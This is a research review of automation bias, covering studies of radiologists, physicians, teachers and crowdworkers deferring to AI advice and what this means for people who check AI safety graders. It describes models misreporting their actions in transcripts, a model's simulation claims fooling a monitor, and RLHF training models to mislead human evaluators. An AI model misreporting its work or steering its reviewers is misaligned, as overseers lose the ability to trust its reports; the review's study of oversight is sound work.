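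Telling people they are accountable for their work may not be enough either. Mosier and colleagues held some pilots accountable for their performance and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis, and conscientious pilots may both check more and feel more accountable. The bonuses in the maze experiment did change behaviour, perhaps because they rewarded each answer rather than performance in general.

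### When does reliance count as a bias?

Some of the behaviour described so far may be reasonable. If a machine is usually right and checking its output takes a lot of effort, a sensible person will accept most of it and will sometimes accept an error. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that "complacency" often seems the natural explanation when it is not the correct one. How people use a computer's help depends on the case, their own skill and the machine's design, and an error may result from a complicated decision under uncertainty.

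The maze experiment illustrates the objection. The AI was right 80% of the time, so checking a maze could gain a participant at most 20% of the bonus on average. For a one-cent bonus, that was a fifth of a cent, which participants earned in about half a second at the study's usual pay of $4 for 20 minutes. For a 50-cent bonus, it was ten cents, or 30 seconds of work. A participant who accepted a wrong exit for a one-cent bonus may have reasonably decided that checking was not worth the time.

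A reviewer who sees evidence against a verdict can still be right to keep it. Suppose the grader clears 1,000 transcripts, ten of which contain misreporting, and a reviewer would call eight of those ten bad, along with 10% of the 990 good ones. The reviewer would then call 107 transcripts bad, but only eight of them would contain misreporting. When this reviewer disagrees with the grader, the grader is right about 93% of the time. But a 7% chance of error is well above the break-even rate in the earlier example, so the reviewer should take a second look before deciding.

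Whether keeping the grader's score is a bias depends largely on how strong the evidence against it is. If the same reviewer found something that appears in only one good transcript in 1,000, such as a claim of approval that the complete log clearly contradicts, they would be right to overrule the grader about eight times out of nine. Keeping the score would then be a bias in the ordinary sense, because the reviewer would be giving the evidence much less weight than it deserves.

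The same standard applies to evidence that the reviewer never looked at, provided that looking would have been worth the effort. The flight experiment nearly meets this standard. The students with the aid knew that it could err and that the gauges never did. The gauges were on the same screen, and the students without the aid watched them without steering noticeably worse. But the experiment didn't specify how much a missed event mattered, so it can't show that the aided students' choice was irrational, only that they could have done better with little apparent downside.

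How much a reviewer should trust an AI grader depends on the grader's error rate for cases like the one under review. A grader may be right 99% of the time overall and still fail on most transcripts in which the target insists that it is in a simulation. Anthropic's monitor failed in such a case, the PyPI upload. A reviewer who relies on the overall figure in these cases trusts the grader too much, even though the figure is correct.

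Reviewers may also skip a check because the harm from a mistake would fall on strangers. This is a problem of incentives, and training in how to weigh evidence would not fix it, because these reviewers may have weighed the evidence well. It still counts as complacency by the definition used here, because they check less than the stakes call for.

Finally, deferring to the grader can be reasonable for someone who only wants the most likely answer but wrong for a reviewer whose job is to provide a second opinion. A reviewer who keeps a score of 2 because the grader is usually right may well be correct, but a colleague who then treats the reviewer's signature as separate confirmation is counting the grader's judgment twice.

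## How often do experts follow wrong AI advice?

How often experts follow wrong AI advice varies between studies. In one experiment, inexperienced radiologists failed to correct about 80% of the wrong suggestions. In another, very experienced radiologists were no more likely to suspect disease when the software wrongly reported it than when they worked alone. Most of the good studies come from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with an agreed diagnosis.

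### Wrong suggestions in radiology

The largest effect comes from an experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 (30%) were wrong.

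*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, breaks the results down by experience. The last column below is calculated from the other two, weighted for 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones.

| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
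| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The third column is the catch rate. The false override rate, calculated from the second column, is 18% to 20%. A radiologist who accepted every AI suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. The two less experienced groups did worse because they corrected few of the AI's errors and overturned about a fifth of its correct ratings. The very experienced group was right about 70% of the time.

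The 80% figure is radiologists' accuracy when the AI's advice was correct, according to *Incorrect AI Advice May Affect Accuracy of Mammogram Readings*, a news report on the study. Radiologists working alone would probably have scored between 20% and 80%, so wrong advice probably accounts for only part of the difference between the two figures. A wrong rating also doesn't always mean a missed cancer, since ratings of 1 and 2 both mean that the mammogram looks benign.

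The main weakness is that the researchers invented the suggestions instead of using a real AI. Sánchez also notes that the error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use and that no patient depended on the answers. The experiment shows that radiologists at every level can be misled, but not how often this happens in a hospital.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery. They read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial AI software and once without. In half of the scans, the software had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel, as an aneurysm. The radiologists rated each stretch of artery from 1 (aneurysm certainly absent) to 4 (certainly present).

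Three of the nine were residents with a year or less of neuroradiology. They gave the harmless features the lowest rating in 19 of 30 readings without the software and in 7 with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 9 times without the software and 21 times with it. Three board-certified radiologists changed less, from 18 lowest ratings to 14, which could be due to chance. Three very experienced neuroradiologists gave 19 lowest ratings both with and without the software.

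A change from 1 to 2 only turns "certainly absent" into "likely absent", so the residents' shift may overstate how often they believed the false finding. The software also helped them find all of the real aneurysms, up from 69% without it. The study's main weakness is that each group had only three people, so the differences could reflect the individuals as much as their experience.

Kim and colleagues tested only false alarms. Many of their readers assumed the makers had tuned the software to miss very little, and worried little about missed aneurysms. A 2026 eye-tracking study, which Sánchez also reviews, suggests they should have worried more. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also looked at those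 cancers less often and more briefly, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

This study allows a cleaner comparison than the BI-RADS experiment because the same people also read the same mammograms without AI. It also supports the attention account of automation bias, since the readers' eyes moved differently with AI. But the study had only ten readers, and the researchers deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors.

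An AI that is usually right can do a lot of good even if people rarely catch its mistakes. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard two readers. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI support. If very experienced radiologists kept their catch rate of 45.5% with an AI that erred in 2% of cases, uncorrected errors would make up about 1% of all ratings, compared with 16% in the experiment. But a low rate of uncorrected errors is less reassuring for safety findings, because a single misjudged transcript may contain the behaviour the test was meant to detect.

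### Doctors advised by a language model

The radiologists received a category or a mark on an image. A language model can give a diagnosis with reasons, which is closer to what a reviewer receives from an AI grader. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

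Three other physicians then scored the answers without knowing who had received which advice. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group whose advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% of cases with planted errors.

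These averages probably understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation. If the scores cover all six cases and only the planted errors lowered them, the loss on each affected case was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some may never have seen the errors.

No group in the trial worked without AI, so part of the difference may be help that the second group didn't get, rather than harm from the wrong advice. The trial also had no untrained physicians, so the course may still have helped, even though it did not make people immune to wrong advice.

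### Advice that the evidence contradicts

A reviewer might learn where a grader fails after working with it for months. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested a much faster version of this learning with physicians recruited online. In the first experiment, 105 physicians decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were uninformative because 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians learned each patient's outcome immediately after deciding.

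The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The right answer was 50 for both, but their ratings averaged 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the others. In a second experiment with 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the right answer was 0 for both groups. Those physicians' ratings averaged 67.6 and 47.2.

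Physicians who followed the labels missed much of the evidence against the labels. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how often such patients recover without the drug. Similarly, an evaluation team that reads only flagged transcripts misses any evidence against the flagging in the transcripts it doesn't read.

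The physicians' behaviour may have been partly reasonable, since the disease was invented, they knew nothing else about the patients, and nobody had told them whether the AI was reliable. Vinas and colleagues accept that following a classification can make sense in that position, but argue that the final ratings should still have reflected the recoveries. Physicians who thought the AI more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more. An earlier study by the same researchers found the same pattern among ordinary internet users, even though it did not present the labels as AI-generated, so people may trust a label whatever its source.

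### Estimates from many studies

In 2012, Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt pooled earlier studies of medical decision software and estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so clinicians who are wrong in 20% of cases without advice would be wrong in about 25% with wrong advice. The effect is much smaller than in the mammography experiment, partly because the pooled estimate compares clinicians who had wrong advice with clinicians who had none.

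The reported rate also depends on what researchers count. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which clinicians changed a correct decision to follow a computer's wrong advice in 6% of cases. This figure excludes anyone who accepted the advice before making their own decision. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of automated heart readings that had wrongly reported an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted a quarter of these readings, and unnecessary drug treatment followed in 10% of cases. Unlike the experiments, that study involved real patients.

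*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, a person and an AI working together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in decision tasks, while creative tasks looked more promising, according to MIT Sloan (2024), the business school where the study was done. The combination was more likely to succeed on tasks where people alone outperformed the AI.

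A reviewer working with an AI grader can be more accurate than the reviewer alone but less accurate than the grader alone. Suppose the reviewer alone judges 80% of transcripts correctly, the grader alone 90%, and the two together 86%. If only overall accuracy mattered, the developer should drop the reviewer. But a safety team might accept a reviewer who wrongly changes some verdicts if the reviewer also catches a few of the grader's dangerous errors, and overall accuracy does not show whether the reviewer catches them.

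### Experts who distrust AI advice

Experts also reject good advice. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues named this tendency algorithm aversion in 2015, after finding that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often avoided it even when it outperformed a human forecaster. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that roughly 75% of studies on the topic have found such distrust and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

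*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as statistically independent. But the same feature in an image may well mislead both a person and an AI, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

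Physicians can also fail to benefit from a strong language model. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggest that the physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but did not test either explanation.

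These results are consistent with the evidence of automation bias. The inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment accepted most of the AI's wrong suggestions and also overturned a fifth of the right ones. They had trouble distinguishing right suggestions from wrong ones, and telling them to trust the AI less would not fix that.

In ordinary clinics, doctors may copy an AI less than experiments suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which researchers found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help and the notes of those who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show what the physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

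In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether 1,339 teachers in Greece would treat a mistake differently because an AI made it. Each teacher saw one student exercise, a checklist showing which of the five answers were correct, and a score of 5 out of 10. The score was always wrong, because every exercise deserved either 8 or 2. The researchers told each teacher that the score came from either a colleague or an AI, and asked for the teacher's own grade.

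When the score was too harsh, the teachers' grades differed from the correct grade by an average of 1.38 points if the score supposedly came from a colleague, and 1.58 points if it supposedly came from an AI. Adjusted for the teachers' backgrounds, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the score was too generous, the label made no clear difference. The teachers thus deferred more to a harsh score when it was attributed to an AI than when it was attributed to a colleague, which is the opposite of algorithm aversion.

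The teachers accepted the AI's harsh grading mistakes even though they thought less of it than of a colleague. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*) that they had rated it less fair, less competent and less accountable. Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness made the AI look more competent. This explanation is tentative because the teachers gave these ratings after grading, and even when the AI was harsh, they rated its ability below the colleague's.

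The label mattered less than the wrong score itself. The score was three points off, and the average remaining error was about 1.5 to 2 points, regardless of who had supposedly given the score. Sánchez describes a similar result for physicians, whose accuracy suffered about equally whether the same wrong advice came from an AI or a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice. Some teachers may also have departed from the checklist on purpose, since several said they consider a student's illness or family situation.

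### What carries over to safety evaluators

None of these experiments tested safety evaluators, whose task is easier in some ways. In the Petri example, a reviewer can search the log to check whether a manager approved a database change. That is easier than judging a faint shadow on a scan, so the radiology figures may be too pessimistic for factual findings like this. But whether a transcript deserves a 2 or a 5 for "concerning" behaviour is a matter of judgment. If safety experts disagree about what counts as concerning, a reviewer's measured catch rate will depend on which experts set the answers. This problem was milder in the aneurysm study, which used the most definitive test for only one of its 20 cases and otherwise relied on two senior specialists, who agreed on every case.

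Reviewers of safety findings are likely to get worse feedback than doctors. A radiologist may learn of a missed cancer when the patient returns, but a reviewer who approves a false finding may never hear of it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the studies behind the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. People and AI tended to do better together in studies where participants learned the outcomes. AI explanations were associated with better joint results when participants had this feedback and worse results when they did not. Other differences between the studies could explain these patterns. The physicians in the drug experiments had feedback after every patient and still misjudged the labels, which suggests that reviewers would need outcomes for cleared transcripts as well as flagged ones.

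A transcript can mislead its reviewer in a way that a mammogram cannot, because the model under test writes much of it, and what the model writes can make its conduct look acceptable. Mythos 5's talk of a simulation had this effect on Anthropic's monitor. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in the advice but kept the case descriptions accurate, so a careful physician could still find the truth in them. Reviewers may catch fewer errors than the medical studies suggest when the evidence in a transcript is slanted in the same direction as the grader's verdict.

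Safety evaluators are suspicious of AI by profession, but this may not protect them from following wrong advice. The teachers deferred to the AI's harsh scores even though they distrusted it, and a course in critical evaluation did not protect the physicians in Pakistan. Evaluators may also direct their suspicion at the model under test rather than at the grader, which their own team has often chosen or built. Experience did help in both radiology experiments, but it was experience with the same kind of image, up to 14 years of it in the aneurysm study, and nobody has spent that long reading transcripts of AI agents.

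Safety reviewers also face different pressures from the radiologists in the aneurysm study, two of whom said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up on the AI's findings even when they doubted them. That made accepting an alarm the safe course, whereas a reviewer close to a release date will find it easier to accept an all-clear, because reopening a cleared transcript could delay the launch. The breast-screening readers who overlooked cancers that the AI had missed are therefore a closer parallel to safety reviewers than the residents who ordered extra scans.

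## How well do people catch the errors of language models?

Safety reviewers often have to judge text by a model that may know more about the subject than they do, whereas the doctors in the medical trials had trained for years to read scans and case histories. Researchers call the problem of supervising such models scalable oversight. In the experiments closest to the reviewer's task, people who checked a language model's answers did no better than if they had accepted every answer, and sometimes did slightly worse.

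### An early success and a second look

The first results were encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues had people answer difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable model. The questions came from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, and QuALITY, a test about long stories. On both tests, people using the model did substantially better than either the model or people alone.

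Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reexamined the transcripts of participants' conversations with a language model. On the factual test, participants sent the model more messages on questions they got wrong (an average of 5.6) than on questions they got right (4.5). In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 5.8 and 3.6. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise copied the model.

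A person who answers the questions they know and copies the model's answers to the rest can outscore both the model and themselves working alone, without catching any errors by questioning the model. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each. The person knows 40 of the answers and guesses the rest, scoring about 55 alone. The model gets 70 right and is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and those they don't. Combining the person's 40 answers with the model's other 60 gives a score of about 82. If a better model gets 90 right, including all 40 that the person knows, the same strategy scores 90, exactly what the model scores alone.

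The message counts are only weak evidence for this explanation, because hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers. The explanation also doesn't fit the story test. In that test, the number of messages had no clear relationship with accuracy, and participants had only five minutes, too little time to read the whole story and know the answer. A safety reviewer who has half an hour to check a long transcript is in a similar position, so this half of the original result still gives some reason for optimism.

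### Questioning the model

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions that few participants could answer alone. In Study 1, 192 people recruited online each received four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave an answer and a probability, questioned GPT-3.5 without consulting any other source, and answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right, and they had advice on how to cross-examine it. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand.

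The participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%. They moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Someone who started at 50% and moved by the average amount would have ended about 82% confident in a right answer from the model and 69% confident in a wrong one.

When the model was wrong, participants ended with the right answer in 72 of 192 cases, a catch rate of about 38%, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The overall accuracy implies that they did not reach the right answer in about 18% of cases when the model was right.

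Even 38%, or 72 of 192 cases, overstates how well participants detected errors. In 20 of the 72, the model argued for the right answer during the chat, despite its earlier mistake. In another 12, the participant had apparently clicked the wrong option, broken the rules, already known the answer or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, or 21% of all cases, participants drew contradictions out of the model or worked out the answer from what it told them. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that is consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

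Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, but the difference in overall accuracy, 73% against 69%, was not statistically significant. The first result came from an analysis the researchers had not planned, so it needs replication.

### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Participants in Study 1 spent only about seven minutes on each question and could not look anything up. Study 2 removed both limits. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they read an answer written by GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI. Half of them also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

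Participants with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%. They would have scored 75% by accepting every answer without doing any research. Their research took nearly 1,700 hours if everyone used the full 20 minutes. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answers, and they also averaged 73%. The best two of those ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants, while two others scored below 60%.

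Researching GPT-4's answers made participants more confident in them, including the wrong ones. *Confirmation Bias* (2026), the published version of the work, is named after this result, since the term means favouring information that supports what one already believes. It quotes participants' explanations. Many treated a failure to find contradicting information as confirmation. One wrote: "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." GPT-4's list of questions was little help when its answer was wrong, as experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions in those cases would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

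A sound search should, on average, lower confidence in a wrong answer, so the participants gave too much weight to what they found. It is less clear that seeing the AI's answer first caused this. Only 12 of the 48 answers were wrong, and online sources on those 12 questions may have misled anyone who read them. A better test would compare these participants with a large group who saw GPT-4's answer only after doing their research.

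Confidence in wrong answers rose even among the last 39 participants, who earned an extra $15 for each right answer. In the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a bonus did reduce acceptance of wrong exits. But anyone can check a maze with enough effort, while a person without legal training may not recognise the passage that refutes an answer about evidence law. A safety reviewer who has lost the skill to read a command log, or never had it, would face the same difficulty.

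Both models date from the first half of 2023. Current models make fewer mistakes on questions like these and probably contradict themselves less, so the methods that worked in the 40 successful conversations may work less often now. But a safety reviewer usually knows the subject better than these participants did, and Recchia and colleagues accept that the bias may not apply to expert judges.

### Labels that drift towards the model's

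AI graders mostly assign scores and labels, and evaluators often test them by comparing their labels with human labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested what happens when the humans see the model's labels first. They hired 410 online workers to label excerpts from recorded community conversations. In the main experiment, workers labelled 200 excerpts about health and vaccines in New York, choosing from 20 themes. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

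When workers saw no suggestions, their majority labels included only 40% of the labels GPT-4 had assigned. When other workers saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, the figure was 81% to 87%, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. All five workers agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels when they saw no suggestions, and on 38% when those labels were already highlighted on the screen.

The suggestions also changed the resulting data. Workers without suggestions found people "basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 excerpts, which made it the rarest motive for getting vaccinated. Workers with suggestions found it in 19, which tied it for second most common. Workers were not faster with suggestions, partly because they had an extra question to answer, but they felt more confident.

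GPT-4 also appeared far more accurate when the researchers scored it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Its average F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and unwarranted labels, was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons. An AI grader could pass a validation test in the same way if the people who supplied the "correct" scores had seen the grader's scores first.

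This experiment can't show how many of the accepted labels were wrong, because the task was subjective and workers often disagreed even without AI. Some suggestions may have reminded people of a theme they had overlooked, and showing five people the same list will make them agree more even if each gives it only a little weight. Schroeder and colleagues point out that researchers normally treat agreement between annotators as a sign of reliability. If two safety reviewers have both seen the grader's score, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the score is right.

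### Training that may make errors more convincing

A reviewer's catch rate also depends on how convincing the model's errors are, which training could affect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers that sound good, the model may learn to produce more of them.

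In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people catch the errors of two small models. In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer about a long passage and its argument for that answer. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. After RLHF training, people approved more of the models' errors, although the models were right about as often as before.

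| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Less effort does not explain the change, because evaluators used the full three minutes in both reading conditions and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. Those programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the students wrote. In the reading task, the trained model's invented evidence was more believable and its arguments were more consistent.

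*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) has since found serious problems in that paper's training set-up. The code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text. Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, because real raters cannot read everything either.

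Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general chatbot ratings, using a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and rewards no longer rose without a rise in accuracy. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the original pattern did not return. The original result may have depended on the older model as well as on the missing text. They did not rerun the programming task, where the cuts were less severe.

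The critique leaves little support for the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, although Chandna and colleagues still consider the risk real. But they did not repeat the human study, and its measurements do not depend on how the texts were produced. Wen and colleagues compared approval rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each reading question had two options, so the evaluators saw different arguments for the same wrong answer. This is close to the direct test that the research on fluent explanations lacked, and evaluators approved the better argument far more often. The arguments differed in both fluency and invented evidence, so the experiment cannot show which persuaded people.

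### Critic models

Another model could point out errors that people miss. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to comment on possible bugs in code. Contractors hid subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and other contractors looked for them. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, but CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs than they did.

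In a separate test on bugs that people had caught before, contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. They reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did, but more than unaided contractors. The assisted contractors often deleted the model's comments but less often added new ones, and their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They therefore helped mainly by removing false alarms. A safety reviewer working this way would still be prone to omission errors, because they would add little that the critic had missed.

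OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings in only 6% of cases.

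This comparison probably overstates the critic's performance. CriticGPT selected which answers went back for review, so those answers were more likely to have faults. Some contractors may also have accepted wrong critiques. If so, automation bias contributed to the 24%.

OpenAI now has a reviewer model check every proposed change to its code. According to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), CriticGPT was not suitable for practical use, and the new reviewer can search the whole codebase and run the code. The team accepted that it would miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because engineers tend to bypass a noisy tool. Engineers change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. That figure reflects how useful the comments are, but doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses.

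CAISI made the opposite choice when it built "overzealous" graders to search for cheating. Both choices can be right by the rule that Trębacz and colleagues give for the value of reporting a problem:

p × S − k − (1 − p) × F

Here p is the chance that the problem is real, S the loss that reporting it would avoid, k the cost of checking it and F the cost of a false alarm. Suppose a check costs $50, a false alarm costs $100 and the problem has a 5% chance of being real. On average, reporting it loses $120 if it is a small bug that would cost $500, but gains $355 if it is a dangerous behaviour that would cost $10,000. A critic for safety findings should therefore flag more than a critic for everyday code, and its human reviewer will have more false alarms to read.

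Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee. They report that fewer accepted changes now need later bug fixes, but they give no figures.

### Experiments on safety evaluators

A limited search found no study in which AI safety evaluators checked the verdicts of AI graders or the reports of auditing agents. The closest is an exercise that Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) mention in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, in which four human teams investigated a model trained to pursue a hidden objective. The exercise tested how well people investigate a model, not how well they check an AI's account of one. Sheshadri and colleagues have released a similar model for testing audit methods. Because its objective is known, researchers could write a false audit report about it and see which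 evaluators notice.

Recent work has instead tested AI models as the judges. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that earlier scores make an AI judge less independent, in tests where those scores were unrelated to the answer's quality. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a record of the steps behind a recommendation shifted AI judges' threshold for accepting it, even though the answer's quality stayed the same. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) finds that a false claim from an earlier screening can change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence. Suppressing the earlier screening's influence can also remove helpful corrections.

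An auditing agent's mistake, like the false tool notes in Liu and Gao's study, could therefore reach the reviewer through the grader's score. But these results can't replace experiments on people, because an AI judge doesn't get bored after 200 transcripts or worry about delaying a launch.

Without such experiments, there is no published catch rate for safety reviewers. The 38% from Study 1 comes from online workers who questioned a 2023 model about law, medicine and Lojban, so it may not apply to safety reviewers. For now, a developer that needs a catch rate has to measure it with its own staff and its own kinds of transcript.

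## Does human review get worse over time?

A reviewer who catches most of a grader's errors in the first week may catch fewer after a year. They may tire during a long session, check less because the grader keeps being right, or lose the skill to judge a transcript without help. The evidence is strongest that people check less when a system keeps being right. Laboratory studies show that people tire, but the largest study of experts at work found no fall in the share of cancers they detected. Evidence that experts lose skill comes mainly from one disputed medical study. None of this research involved safety evaluators.

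### Tiring within a session

During the Second World War, radar operators started to miss aircraft and submarines 30 to 45 minutes into a shift. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement and have since found it in many other tasks. The review *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% during 30 minutes of monotonous work.

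Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, according to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025). Researchers still disagree about whether a tired observer becomes worse at detecting targets or only needs more evidence before reporting one. Klein and Feltmate also raise the possibility that observers stop looking for part of the time.

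Unlike Mackworth's observers, the experts studied in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) set their own pace, and their misses could harm patients. The 360 experts worked in England's breast screening programme and examined mammograms from about 1.07 million women. They found the same share of cancers late in a run of 200 cases as early on, although most had by then worked for over two hours without a real break.

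The experts also raised fewer false alarms. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% at the start of a session to 3.2% by the 200th case, and their average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. In one arm of the trial, two experts read each batch in opposite orders and both recalled fewer women as they went on, so an uneven mix of cases does not explain the drop. In signal detection terms, their ability to tell cases apart held steady while their threshold for recalling a woman rose.

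A higher threshold does no harm if it only removes needless recalls, but it can also reduce detections. In a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists, false recalls fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, and detected cancers fell by 5%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have risen in both countries but had a larger effect in Norway. They also point out that the Norwegian radiologists may have put difficult cases aside for later, which would make tiredness a less likely explanation.

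Safety reviewers usually set their own pace too, so the English result is a better guide to their work than the clock experiment. But two hours is enough time to read more than 100 women's mammograms and only about four long transcripts. If a reviewer's attention fades, it may fade within a single transcript, perhaps between messages 20 and 47, and a study that counts whole cases would not detect that. A rising threshold could also do more harm in safety review, because a reviewer who wants stronger evidence late in the day will leave more of the grader's wrong all-clears uncorrected.

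### Checking less as the AI keeps being right

People can also relax because a machine has given them no reason to worry. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared people who supervised automation of constant reliability with people who supervised automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was substantially worse at noticing failures. But when monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied.

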